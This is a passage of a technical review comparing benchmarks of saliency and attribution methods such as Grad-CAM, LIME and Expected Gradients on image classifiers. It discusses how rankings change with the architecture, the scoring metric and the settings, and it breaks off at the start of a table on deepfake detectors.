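Large benchmarks on general image classifiers vary the network, the images and the score. One of the broadest is LATEC (Klein and colleagues, 2024).

### How LATEC is built

LATEC contains 7,560 combinations of dataset, network, explanation method and score. Only 2,700 use ordinary images, and the rest use 3D medical scans or point clouds, which store an object as a set of points in space. The image part has three datasets (ImageNet, retina scans and aerial photographs) and three networks (the convolutional networks ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-b0, and a vision transformer). Fourteen methods ran on all three networks, and three more that use attention weights ran only on the transformer. LATEC evaluated each combination on 50 images.

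Of the 20 scores, 11 measure faithfulness, six measure stability and three measure complexity. Most of the faithfulness scores, including deletion, insertion, IROF and ROAD, remove or restore parts of the image. Faithfulness correlation removes random sets of pixels and checks whether the detector's score falls further when the heatmap rates the removed pixels as more important. Sufficiency instead checks whether images with similar heatmaps get the same verdict. Klein and colleagues warn that sufficiency hardly works on ImageNet, because a sample of 50 images from 1,000 classes almost never includes several from the same class.

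The aggregate-then-rank rule turns the scores into one average rank per property. The team discarded negative importance values before scoring to allow a fair comparison with the CAM methods, which show only positive evidence.

### First and last place

Expected Gradients came first in faithfulness and was at or near the top in stability. It is integrated gradients with many baselines instead of one:

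EGᵢ = E[ (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ ]

The method averages over random reference images *x*′ and random values of α between 0 and 1, so nobody has to decide that a color such as black means "absent".

The next table shows image results for eight of the fourteen methods that ran on every network. Klein and colleagues ranked 17 methods on the transformer. To make those ranks comparable with the other networks' ranks, the table leaves out the three attention methods and renumbers the others from 1 to 14. Tied methods get the average of the places they share, so a rank ending in .5 is a tie, and three methods tied for first each get a rank of 2.

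| Method | Faithfulness, convolutional | Faithfulness, transformer | Stability, convolutional | Stability, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Gradients | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| DeepSHAP | 2 | 2 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 | 6.5 | 2 | 9.5 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 4 | 11 | 4.5 | 12.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 6 | 4.5 | 8 | 4 |
| LRP | 11.5 | 13.5 | 2 | 11 |
| Kernel SHAP | 13 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| LIME | 14 | 13.5 | 14 | 12.5 |

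Across all networks, LIME's median faithfulness rank was 16 out of 17. It came last on five of the eleven faithfulness scores, including deletion and insertion. LIME ranked first on one deepfake detector, but the settings there were very different. LATEC's LIME used a fixed grid of squares instead of superpixels, because computing superpixels for so many images would have taken too long. With squares 16 pixels wide, a 224×224 image has 196 of them, and LIME tried only ten masks per image instead of the usual 1,000 or so. Ten measurements cannot determine 196 coefficients, so the regression sets nearly all of them to zero. Which squares remain depends heavily on which masks LIME drew, and this would also make the heatmap unstable. Kernel SHAP was also limited to ten samples per image.

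The small number of masks may be only part of the explanation. On point clouds, LIME also used ten samples but had the best average faithfulness rank of all 14 methods. However, it used a different type of regression there, which spreads importance over all features instead of keeping a few. Klein and colleagues advise against LIME and Kernel SHAP for high-dimensional data such as photographs, but their results support that advice only for the settings they used. They checked whether reasonable changes of settings affect the scores for Expected Gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, but not for LIME.

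Expected Gradients, which ranked first in LATEC, is also called Gradient SHAP. Under that name, it was one of the methods that gave a visible watermark about twice the average importance in the experiments by Clark and colleagues, whether or not the network had learned to use the watermark. A method with this fault can still lead LATEC, because LATEC compares methods only with each other. Klein and colleagues say that they did not try to establish how faithful any single method is, and they included no artificial baseline such as an edge filter. *XAI-Units* (2025) instead tests methods on synthetic cases with a known right answer.

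### Grad-CAM on two kinds of network

Klein and colleagues describe Grad-CAM as average in faithfulness but highly stable on images. Judging from the table, the average faithfulness seems to combine two different results. On convolutional networks, Grad-CAM ranked third in faithfulness and tied for first in stability. On the transformer, it ranked in the middle for faithfulness and lower still for stability, and Grad-CAM++ fell even further.

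Most other methods ranked roughly the same across architectures, and the overall rankings for different architectures correlated positively. Klein and colleagues name two exceptions, the CAM methods and LRP. They suggest that the last layers of different networks may represent different things, which would affect any method that builds its heatmap from those layers. They recommend averaging over several layers, though this makes the heatmap less focused. Tsigos and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM++ over all the convolutional layers of their deepfake detector, and it still did poorly.

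Part of the change may come from how the team adapted Grad-CAM and LRP, since both procedures were somewhat different on transformers. A transformer has no convolutional feature maps, so for Grad-CAM they rearranged the patch values into a grid. They also used the absolute values of negative results, which Grad-CAM normally discards, because many heatmaps would otherwise have been empty. For LRP, they used different rules for dividing the score on the two kinds of network, and on transformers the shares no longer add up to the original score.

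### Whether the scores agree more than chance

An average rank means little if the individual scores rank the method at random. Klein and colleagues checked for this with Levene's test, a standard test for comparing variances. If *n* methods are ranked at random, the variance of one method's rank is

(*n*² − 1) / 12

Random ranks among 17 methods have a variance of 24, or a standard deviation of 4.9 places. For each pairing of dataset and network, the test checks whether the ranks a method gets from different scores vary significantly less than this. The significance level was 10%, so random ranks would be expected to pass in about one case in ten.

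For Kernel SHAP, Expected Gradients and DeepSHAP, the scores agreed more than chance in a large majority of cases. For occlusion, Gradient × Input, DeepLIFT and Score-CAM (a CAM method that weights each feature map by the detector's response to it instead of by gradients), they agreed more than chance in only about 27% of cases. Occlusion never passed this test on faithfulness. A failure is weak evidence of randomness, because each test uses at most eleven ranks, and only three for complexity. A pass doesn't show that a method is good, either. The scores agree about Kernel SHAP mainly because most of them rank it near the bottom.

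Occlusion's results show one reason the metrics disagree. It ranked third on region perturbation, which removes square patches, but 12th on insertion, 15th on deletion and 16th on pixel flipping, which all work with much finer units. Occlusion builds its heatmap by covering squares, so region perturbation largely repeats the method's own procedure. Han and colleagues had found the same kind of bias in tabular data.

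Scores that work in similar ways, such as pixel flipping, deletion and insertion, also ranked the saliency methods similarly. ROAD, which was designed to correct a weakness of these three scores, correlated negatively with them. Guided backpropagation, for example, ranked second on pixel flipping and last on ROAD. This could mean that out-of-distribution inputs had distorted the older scores. But ROAD also depends on a noise level that Klein and colleagues found they had to tune carefully, so we can't tell from this disagreement which score is right.

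### How averaging ranks can hide disagreement

Suppose a study ranks three methods with four faithfulness scores, and then adds insertion, which happens to rank them exactly as deletion does.

| Method | Deletion | Pixel flipping | IROF | ROAD | Average of four | Insertion | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.0 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Y | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
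| Z | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 3 | 2.2 |

The methods tie overall on four scores, although X is always either the best or the worst and Y is always in between. The fifth score adds no new information about the methods, but it breaks the tie and puts X first. If the study had instead added a second score resembling IROF, Z would have come first.

LATEC has examples of both problems. For faithfulness on images, DeepLIFT and an attention method based on LRP both have an average rank of 7.5, so the averages don't help a user choose between them. DeepLIFT came seventh on four of the eleven scores, while the attention method came first on three, 16th on two and last on one. The attention method's ranks have a standard deviation of 6.0, more than random ranks would have on average.

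Three of the six scores in the stability ranking are near-duplicates. These "relative stability" scores divide the change in the heatmap by the change in the image, in the network's internal values or in its output. On images, the ranks they give a method never differ by more than one, so counting them separately would give nearly the same ranking triple weight. The next table uses their average as a single score.

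| Method | Average stability rank, six scores | Relative stability counted once |
|---|---|---|
| Expected Gradients | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Plain gradient | 5.5 | 6.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| Guided backpropagation | 8.0 | 6.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 8.3 | 6.7 |
| LIME | 14.5 | 13.3 |

Expected Gradients still comes first, but its lead shrinks from 1.3 places to 0.6. Guided backpropagation, which failed the 2018 randomisation test, rises from seventh to second among the 17 methods. LIME stays near the bottom. The top and bottom of the ranking are therefore more dependable than the order in the middle.

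Klein and colleagues report the standard deviation of each method's ranks next to the average, which would distinguish a method that ranks in the middle on every score from one that ranks high on some and low on others. It doesn't reveal duplicate scores, because duplicates make a method's ranks look more consistent than they are. Klein and colleagues included 20 scores so that a few couldn't decide the result, but this works only if the scores are different enough.

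### Why coarse heatmaps count as complex

The three complexity scores agreed almost perfectly, which made Klein and colleagues suspicious. LRP ranked as the simplest method on all three and Expected Gradients as the most complex. Grad-CAM had an average rank of 12, although its heatmaps are soft blobs that look simpler than LRP's scattered points.

All three scores depend only on the pixels' importance values, not on their positions. One counts the pixels above a threshold, another measures how unequally importance is distributed, and the third computes the entropy as in Efficient MPRT, but with *p*ᵢ as pixel *i*'s share of the total importance. With natural logarithms, a heatmap that equally marks 10,000 adjacent pixels has an entropy of 9.2, while one that equally marks 1,000 pixels scattered across the image has an entropy of 6.9, so the scattered pixels count as simpler.

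Grad-CAM can hardly score well under such a rule, because a single cell of its map, when 32 pixels wide, covers 1,024 pixels. Klein and colleagues suspect that the scores worked acceptably on the tiny images their inventors tested them on. They recommend new scores or careful user studies. Their own complexity ranking is best left out of any choice between LIME, Grad-CAM and the gradient methods.

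### Eight datasets and a random baseline

The 2022 benchmark by Gevaert and colleagues already included Expected Gradients, although Klein and colleagues write that no relevant related study had examined it. Gevaert's team used 256 correctly classified images from each of eight datasets to test whether each of 14 methods scored significantly better than random importance values, a baseline that LATEC lacks.

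The results depended largely on image size. On 28×28-pixel images of digits and clothing, most methods beat the random heatmap on nearly every score. On larger photographs, Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP did well on some scores, while DeepSHAP, DeepLIFT and Expected Gradients did well on others. The same split appeared on two of the three datasets of 32×32-pixel images. On the third, which shows house numbers, DeepSHAP, DeepLIFT and Expected Gradients beat the random heatmap on every score.

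Gevaert and colleagues think the cause may be granularity, since Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP mark large areas while the other three methods mark individual pixels. Their results on a score called impact coverage fit this explanation. To calculate it, they paste in a patch optimised to change the network's prediction, then measure the overlap (IoU) between the patch and the pixels each method rates most important. Because the patch is known to have caused the change, this avoids the usual doubt about which part of the image the network used. Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP clearly did best, and impact coverage ranked the methods more consistently from image to image than any other score. But a patch is a compact, filled area, which suits coarse heatmaps for the same reason that large skin lesions do.

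Unlike most of the scores, those that differ only in whether the most or the least important pixels are removed first were strongly correlated, and Gevaert and colleagues suggest that benchmarks could save time by using only one of the two orders. Rong and colleagues found that the two orders ranked methods quite differently when removed pixels were filled with the average colour, but the two studies correlated different things, which may be why their results seem to conflict. Gevaert and colleagues computed the correlation across images for each method separately and then averaged over the methods. That shows whether the images with good results on one score also have good results on the other, but two scores can be correlated in this way and still rank the methods differently.

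They advise developers to run a small benchmark on their own model and images. In a worked example on ImageNet, they began with 64 images, dropped every score with a Krippendorff's α below 0.3, and kept only one score from each strongly correlated group. Grad-CAM and DeepSHAP were competitive on the remaining scores. Grad-CAM did better on most of them, but DeepSHAP did much better on IROF and on the number of pixels that must be removed to change the prediction. They judged LIME and Kernel SHAP comparable but much slower to compute.

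Two of these results differ from LATEC's. LIME was competitive in one benchmark and near the bottom in the other, and LATEC's ranking by IROF put two CAM methods, Score-CAM and Grad-CAM++, ahead of DeepSHAP. The benchmarks differ in the network, the versions of the methods and the way of combining images, so it is impossible to tell which difference mattered. A method that does well on a score in one team's benchmark may not do well when another team uses the same score.

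### Ranking the rankings

Duan, Li and colleagues (2024) focused on such inconsistencies in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*. They compared eight methods: the plain gradient, Gradient × Input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, DeepLIFT, Deconvolution, LRP and Guided Grad-CAM. They did not test LIME or ordinary Grad-CAM. They used six convolutional architectures and four datasets, covering aerial photographs, food, ImageNet and scenes. Their list of trained networks covers 13 of the 24 possible pairings, although they describe the combinations as exhaustive. They tested each network with two orders of removal, most important first and least important first, for a total of 26 test cases.

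They report three findings:

- Changing the architecture, the dataset or the order of removal can produce highly divergent rankings.
- Rankings stay remarkably consistent between checkpoints, which are copies of one network saved at different points during training.
- ROAD does no better than simple baselines at making rankings consistent once the networks and datasets are more varied.

The second finding suggests that the disagreements are not just random noise, since noise would also reorder the methods from one checkpoint to the next. It also means that a developer who continues to train a network may not need to repeat the comparison every time. The finding doesn't cover training a second network from a new random start.

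The third finding limits what Rong and colleagues had shown for ROAD, which they had tested on CIFAR-10 and food photographs with two versions of ResNet. Duan and colleagues also object that ROAD replaces a pixel with another plausible value instead of removing it, and that nobody can guarantee this value has a neutral effect on the prediction.

To combine the 26 rankings, Duan and colleagues propose a score named Meta-Rank. Let *P* be the share of test cases in which method *p* ranks above method *q*. The difference between their Meta-Rank values κ should then be

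κ_p − κ_q = log[ *P* / (1 − *P*) ]

If *p* ranks higher in 20 of the 26 cases, the difference is log(20/6), or 1.2. If each method ranks higher in 13, the difference is zero. Eight methods form 28 pairs, and eight values of κ usually cannot match all 28 differences exactly. If X usually ranks above Y, Y above Z, and Z above X, no set of values can express this cycle, so the final list, like an average rank, would show an order or a tie instead.

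Duan and colleagues left out vision transformers because, they say, most explanation methods cannot be applied to them directly. That is too sweeping, since LATEC ran 14 such methods on a transformer, though it had to adapt some. *M4* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) applied one set of faithfulness scores to both images and text. Using the same scores makes the results easier to compare, but any bias in the scores toward a type of heatmap would affect both sets of results.

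The benchmarks appear to contradict each other on whether a ranking carries over to a new network or dataset. Klein and colleagues say that it typically does, Duan and colleagues say that it often doesn't, and Gevaert and colleagues advise measuring the ranking again for each use. Some of the conflict probably comes from what they compared. LATEC averages over many scores before comparing datasets, which evens out differences that Duan and colleagues would count as disagreement. It also includes methods that rank far apart on images, such as Expected Gradients and LIME, whose order is hard to reverse. The eight methods in the Meta-Rank study all pass a signal backward through the network, and several produce similar heatmaps, so small changes in the scores could easily swap their ranks.

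## How architecture and settings change the ranking

Studies that vary the network suggest that most methods keep roughly the same rank across networks, but Grad-CAM and related methods can drop from first to last. On a single network, changing settings such as the layer, the baseline or the replacement content can also reorder the methods.

### From ResNet to newer transformers

Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, ran 13 methods on eight networks, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The networks were the convolutional ResNet-50, the standard vision transformer ViT-B/16, and six newer designs, most of which restrict or simplify attention to save computing time. For example, patches in Swin-B exchange information only within small windows, and EfficientViT uses linear attention, which takes less computation.

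The table gives pointing-game scores for a box around the object. The boxes are large and usually central, so a random pixel scores about 0.61.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | PVT-v2 | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Occlusion | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
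| LIME | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| RISE | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.78 |

Grad-CAM tied for first on ResNet-50 but came last of eleven methods on EfficientViT-B2. Nishankar and colleagues found that the rank correlation between pairs of networks averaged 0.35, and was only 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2. They conclude that rankings transfer weakly between networks and that testing on ResNet alone is no longer enough.

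Much of this instability comes from Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++. Without them, the same published scores give an average correlation of 0.60, and the correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 rises to 0.87. LATEC also found the CAM methods to be an exception. Real differences remain at an average of 0.60. For example, LIME ranked second on ViT-B/16 but eighth on EfficientViT-B1, the smaller of the two EfficientViT networks.

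Nishankar and colleagues attribute Grad-CAM's failure on EfficientViT to its linear attention, which gives every position information from the whole image. Across 20 images, they found that the strength of the final feature maps varied about half as much from place to place as in Swin-B (0.29 against 0.56, relative to the average). Such flat maps make it hard for Grad-CAM to locate an object. The networks also range from about 9 to 88 million parameters, so size is another possible cause.

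The pointing game overstates Grad-CAM's accuracy on the networks where it does well. On Swin-B, Grad-CAM's highest-scoring pixel was always inside the bounding box, but only 51% of its importance fell inside the object's exact outline, compared with 18% expected by chance. By this stricter score, VarGrad tied with or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks. Nishankar and colleagues did not compute this score for LIME or the other perturbation methods.

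The pointing-game figures may also be less precise than they look. For three of the networks, every score is a multiple of 0.02, as it would be if it came from 50 images instead of the stated 1,000.

Grad-CAM++ has a second problem on some transformers. Nishankar and colleagues added slight noise to each image three times and recorded the largest change in the heatmap. The average for Grad-CAM++ was 0.19 on ResNet-50 and 17.2 on ViT-B/16. Its formula shows how this can happen. For a cell with gradient *g*, the coefficient simplifies to

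1 / (2 + *g*Σ*F*)

where Σ*F* is the sum of the feature map. ResNet-50's last feature maps contain no negative values, and Grad-CAM++ ignores cells with a negative gradient, so the denominator is always at least 2. A transformer's features can be negative. If *g*Σ*F* comes close to −2, the denominator is nearly zero and the coefficient becomes enormous.

Negative features can't be the whole cause, because Grad-CAM++ was stable on Swin-B. Nishankar and colleagues argue that the near-zero denominators occur when attention connects all patches at once. In a repeat with 100 images on ViT-B/16, the median change was 2.0 but the largest was 523, so a few images account for most of the average.

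These results do not show whether faithfulness rankings carry over. One of the study's two faithfulness scores was close to zero for every method on every network, and the other showed no significant difference between the methods after correction for multiple tests.

### Removing one patch at a time

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, designed a faithfulness score that can be compared between networks. It works as follows:

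1. Fine-tune the network on ImageNet with one random patch blanked out in half of the training images, so that a blank patch is no longer unfamiliar.
2. Divide each test image into 16 patches, blank them one at a time, and record how far the score falls each time.
3. Add up the heatmap's values in each patch.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the sums and the falls, and average it over all images.

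ROAR trains new networks for every explanation method, whereas here all methods explain the same fine-tuned network. The blank patches are also placed at random, so their position is unrelated to the class. The fine-tuned network is similar but not identical to the original. For ResNet-50, the probability of the correct class differed by 0.049 on average between the two, compared with 0.133 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16.

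The score defines importance narrowly, as the effect of removing a single patch. On the invented three-region detector, removing A, B or C alone lowers the detector's output by 0, 0 and 0.2. Occlusion's heatmap matches these drops exactly, so its correlation is 1, while Kernel SHAP's values of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 give a correlation of −1. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and argue that any simple explanation has to approximate the network somehow.

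One study compared VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. Scores were highest on VGG-16 and lowest on ViT-B/16, but the order of the methods remained "fairly stable". Among ResNets with 18, 50, 101 and 152 layers, scores fell as depth increased. Removing batch normalisation, a step that rescales the values inside a network during training, raised the scores of all the methods examined.

The best method can change from one network to another even when the overall ranking is fairly stable. Grad-CAM and a close variant tended to be best on networks where explanations scored well, while integrated gradients with a random baseline tended to be best where explanations scored badly. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the last layer may be enough to explain a simple network, while a complex one requires a method that considers the whole network. They did not test LIME.

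The choice of network can matter more than the choice of method. On the standard ResNet-50, the best method that works on any network scored 0.255. B-cos ResNet-50, a version designed to be interpretable, scored 0.314 with its built-in heatmap. BagNet-33, which adds up evidence from small squares of the image, scored 0.797 with its own. The score favors this design because a sum over small squares almost divides into separate contributions from the 16 patches. These figures don't rank explanation methods, since each built-in heatmap explains its own network. Replacing ResNet-50 with BagNet-33 would also reduce accuracy, since BagNet-33 reached 68.4% after fine-tuning, compared with 76.9% for ResNet-50.

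Hesse et al. and Nishankar et al. therefore disagree less than their summaries suggest. The 2024 study measured faithfulness on three established designs, and the 2026 study measured localisation on several newer ones. Both results are compatible with a ranking that mostly holds across ordinary networks but does not hold for CAM methods when the last layer works differently.

### Heatmaps for two classes

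A heatmap for "terrier" should differ from one for "sofa" if the method explains the class the user asked about. In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) tested this on four convolutional networks. For each image, they computed heatmaps for the network's two most likely classes, then measured how many of the hottest 5% of pixels the two heatmaps shared. A method passed if the median overlap was significantly below 50%.

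The paper that proposes CASE tests it alongside five existing CAM methods. Among the existing methods, Ablation-CAM weights each feature map by how far the score falls when that map is removed, and LayerCAM weights each cell of a feature map by its own positive gradient. CASE takes Grad-CAM's gradient and subtracts the part it shares with the gradients of the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target.

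| Method | ConvNeXt | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | DenseNet-201, last convolutional layer | DenseNet-201, final normalisation layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Ablation-CAM | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Grad-CAM++ | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| LayerCAM | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Score-CAM | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| CASE | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

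On DenseNet-201, all six methods passed when Williamson and colleagues took the heatmap from the last convolutional layer, but four failed when it came from the normalisation layer just before the classifier. They got the same convolutional-layer result each time they retrained the network on CIFAR-100 with five random seeds, and concluded that the architecture itself makes heatmaps class-specific. The four failures, reported in their last column, contradict this because the network was the same.

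DenseNet's design may explain the pass. Each layer adds 32 feature maps to those from earlier layers, and the classifier receives all 1,920. A heatmap from the last convolutional layer covers only the final 32, of which fewer than 20 are active for a typical class. These maps may respond to different classes in different places, but they are a small part of what the classifier uses. The pass is therefore better evidence about the choice of layer than about the architecture.

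Failing the test isn't always a fault, either. The second choice is often a similar class, such as another breed of terrier, and the same part of the dog may be good evidence for both. Nor does passing show that a heatmap is faithful. Grad-CAM++ passed on VGG-19, yet removing the pixels it marked lowered the network's confidence by only 0.10, the smallest fall of the six methods. (The paper's text lists it among the methods with a larger fall than CASE, but its table gives CASE a fall of 0.13.)

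### Ranking the networks instead of the methods

A developer might also want to know which network has the most stable explanations. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, argue that this question has no answer until someone names the explanation method. They trained three convolutional networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes, first with most of each network frozen and then with more layers free to change. They compared the heatmaps from epoch 8, during the first phase, with those from epoch 19, near the end of the second. (An epoch is one pass through the training images.)

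The comparison covers the 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly at both points. Stability is the overlap (IoU) between the areas marked in the two heatmaps, with the cut-off at 0.2.

| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

Of the three networks, InceptionV3 looks most stable with LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 looks most stable with Grad-CAM++. ResNet50V2 is last with both methods, so this is not the complete reversal that Elangovan and Ting describe. The experiment is evidence that a ranking of networks depends on the explanation method. It gives no example of a ranking of methods that depends on the network, since LayerCAM is more stable than Grad-CAM++ on all three.

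The averages also depend on how much each disease counts. Elangovan and Ting weighted rare classes more heavily, so tuberculosis makes up more than half of each average despite accounting for 4.2% of the test images. For COVID-19, InceptionV3's overlap was 0.720 with LayerCAM and 0.404 with Grad-CAM++, a much larger gap than for tuberculosis (0.775 and 0.688).

Stability of this kind isn't necessarily good. The second phase of training changed the networks and made them more accurate, so they may have learned to use different evidence. If so, a faithful heatmap would also change, and a high overlap could mean that the method failed to show the difference. Elangovan and Ting still seem right to recommend that anyone who claims a network's explanations are stable, for instance in an application to a medical regulator, should state which method produced them.

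### Comparing methods at the same layer

Grad-CAM normally starts from the last convolutional layer, while integrated gradients goes back to the pixels. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, argue that this makes the usual comparison unfair, because Grad-CAM only has to explain the short final part of the network. They split the network into two functions:

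*f*(*x*) = *f*_explain(*f*_pre(*x*))

The method treats the first part, *f*_pre, as preparation and explains only the second, *f*_explain. In Grad-CAM, *f*_pre usually contains all the convolutional layers, while in integrated gradients it is empty. But any method can start at any layer if it treats the feature maps there as its input.

Rao and colleagues applied gradient, CAM and perturbation methods at the input, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer of VGG11 and ResNet-18. They used mosaics of four photographs, each classified by the network with at least 99% confidence. In their strictest test, the network processes the photographs separately and each class score can depend on only one of them, so any importance assigned to the others is a mistake. The top-left and bottom-right photographs show the same class, to catch methods that mark everything resembling the class, even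 where the score didn't use it.

When Rao and colleagues compared methods at the same layer, the differences between some of them "essentially vanish". For networks such as ResNet, there is a mathematical reason to expect this at the last layer. ResNet averages each final feature map over its *Z* cells and adds up the averages with learned weights *w*ₖ:

*f* = *b* + Σₖ *w*ₖ × (1/*Z*) Σ *F*ᵏ(*u*, *v*)

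The derivative of the score with respect to any cell of map *k* is therefore *w*ₖ/*Z* for every image. Grad-CAM gives a cell the value Σₖ (*w*ₖ/*Z*)*F*ᵏ(*u*, *v*), with negative results set to zero. Gradient × Input multiplies the same derivative by the same feature values, so adding its results over the maps gives the same sum. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero also gives this sum, because the derivative it averages is constant. Setting the cell to zero, as occlusion would, lowers the score by the same amount.

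At this layer, all four methods produce the same heatmap, except that Grad-CAM drops negative values. If Grad-CAM beats integrated gradients on a ResNet under the usual settings, the gap must come from the layer, the dropped negative values or the baseline. The result doesn't extend to earlier layers, where the rest of the network is no longer a weighted sum.

Rao and colleagues also found that smoothing the heatmaps of some methods, including integrated gradients, greatly improved their localisation, though the benefit differed between architectures. Some of Grad-CAM's advantage on large targets may therefore come from the smoothness of its heatmaps, which can be matched by blurring those of another method.

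Applying every method at the same layer isolates the rule each uses to assign importance, but a user may still prefer to compare them at their usual layers, since most software produces those heatmaps. Enlarging a heatmap from the last layer to the size of the picture also means treating each cell as a description of the square beneath it, although the cell draws on a much wider area.

On a transformer, even the "standard" layer for Grad-CAM can be chosen in more than one way. In the main test by Nishankar and colleagues, Grad-CAM's average change under slight noise on ViT-B/16 was 1.94, ranking it ninth of 13 methods for stability. When they repeated the measurement on 100 of the images with their own short program, which uses the features entering the last transformer block, the value fell to 0.27, which would have ranked third. They attribute the difference to the software and the target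 layer. A published rank for Grad-CAM on a transformer is hard to interpret unless the study specifies both.

### LIME's superpixels and masks

LIME requires the user to choose the number of superpixels and masks, rather than a layer. The comparisons used very different values. LATEC used only ten masks per image, while the deepfake study that ranked LIME first used 2,000 masks for about 50 superpixels.

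Standard regression theory shows roughly what these numbers do. Suppose LIME hides each superpixel in half the masks and counts all masks equally. Each coefficient then has a standard error of about

2*s* / √*n*

where *n* is the number of masks and *s* is the standard deviation of the part of the score that the linear model can't reproduce. If *s* is 0.2, the error is 0.013 with 1,000 masks and 0.009 with 2,000. The error of the difference between two coefficients is about 1.4 times as large. With 1,000 masks, two superpixels with true coefficients of 0.10 and 0.08 could easily change places from one run to the next. The formula doesn't apply to LATEC, which used fewer masks than squares.

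Smaller superpixels make the problem worse. If the evidence is spread evenly, cutting each superpixel into four gives each piece about a quarter of the original coefficient, but the error stays about the same, so keeping the same relative precision takes 16 times as many masks. Large superpixels need fewer masks but can't separate a small forged area from its surroundings.

The effect of these settings on LIME's rank is largely unknown, because the deepfake comparisons and LATEC each ran LIME with a single configuration. Krishna and colleagues varied the number of altered copies, but only with hand-drawn superpixels.

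### Baselines and signs

The main setting for integrated gradients is the baseline. Hesse and colleagues tried a baseline of zeros, which is close to the average colour after the usual image preprocessing, and a baseline of random values. The table gives the results on ResNet-50, with and without the fine-tuning that makes blank patches familiar to the model.

| Method | With fine-tuning | Without fine-tuning |
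|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, random baseline | 0.255 | 0.261 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.236 | 0.342 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.213 | 0.319 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.196 | 0.208 |
| RISE | 0.131 | 0.192 |
| Plain gradient | 0.127 | 0.183 |
| Integrated gradients, random baseline, signs dropped | 0.125 | 0.209 |

In the first column, Grad-CAM beats integrated gradients with the zero baseline but loses to it with the other baseline. The zero baseline did worse even though the test also blanked the patches with zeros, the opposite of the bias Han and colleagues found in tabular data.

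The random baseline sometimes does worse. On FunnyBirds, a collection of artificial birds whose body parts researchers can remove one at a time, integrated gradients scored 0.587 with zeros and 0.562 with random values. RISE's score on ImageNet fell from 0.131 to 0.065 when it filled hidden areas with random values.

The blank patches in the test mattered much less. When Hesse and colleagues used random values instead of zeros for both fine-tuning and testing, the ranking had a correlation of 0.99 with the original, and with blur the correlation was 0.96. Fine-tuning had a larger effect at the top of the table, where Grad-CAM leads by a wide margin if the model isn't fine-tuned.

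Dropping the signs of the importance values cut the score of integrated gradients by half, from 0.255 to 0.125. Many studies drop them, including Nishankar and colleagues, who converted every heatmap to absolute values before scoring it. Grad-CAM already removes negative values, so the conversion puts integrated gradients at a disadvantage in any comparison of the two. In the more common test, which removes patches one after another without restoring them, absolute values scored higher (0.273 against 0.198). But when Hesse and colleagues recomputed the heatmap after every removal, signed values scored higher in this test too. They suggest that signs matter most when the altered image is still close to the one the heatmap explains.

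### Hiding regions with pixels from an altered copy

Perturbation methods have a similar setting, which is what they use to cover parts of the image. Grey or blurred patches can themselves look like tampering, so Tsigos and two colleagues from the 2024 comparison tried a less visible replacement in *Improving the Perturbation-Based Explanation of Deepfake Detectors* (2025). They make a copy of the fake image that looks the same to a person but is classified as real by the detector, then cover regions of the original with pixels from the copy.

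Making the copy requires only the detector's score. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that the detector gives to "real":

1. Draw 40 images of random noise *u*ⱼ. Add a tiny amount of each to the current copy and subtract the same amount from it, and run the detector on both results.
2. Estimate which way to change every pixel to raise *F*: ĝ = 1/(2*n*σ) × Σⱼ [*F*(*x* + σ*u*ⱼ) − *F*(*x* − σ*u*ⱼ)] *u*ⱼ, where *n* is 40 and σ is 0.001.
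3. Move every pixel one brightness level out of 255 in that direction.
4. Repeat until the detector answers "real", up to 80 times.

LIME, SHAP, Sobol and RISE then run as usual, except that a hidden region shows the copy's pixels. The copy adds about 16 seconds per image, raising LIME's total time from 4.4 to 20.8 seconds and Sobol's from 0.4 to 16.9 seconds.

The team reused the detector, the images and the noise test from the 2024 comparison. The table gives the share of fakes that the detector still recognised after noise was added to the three highest-ranked segments, so lower is better. In each cell, the first number is for the usual replacement content and the second is for pixels from the copy.

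| Method | DeepFakes | Face2Face | FaceSwap | NeuralTextures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
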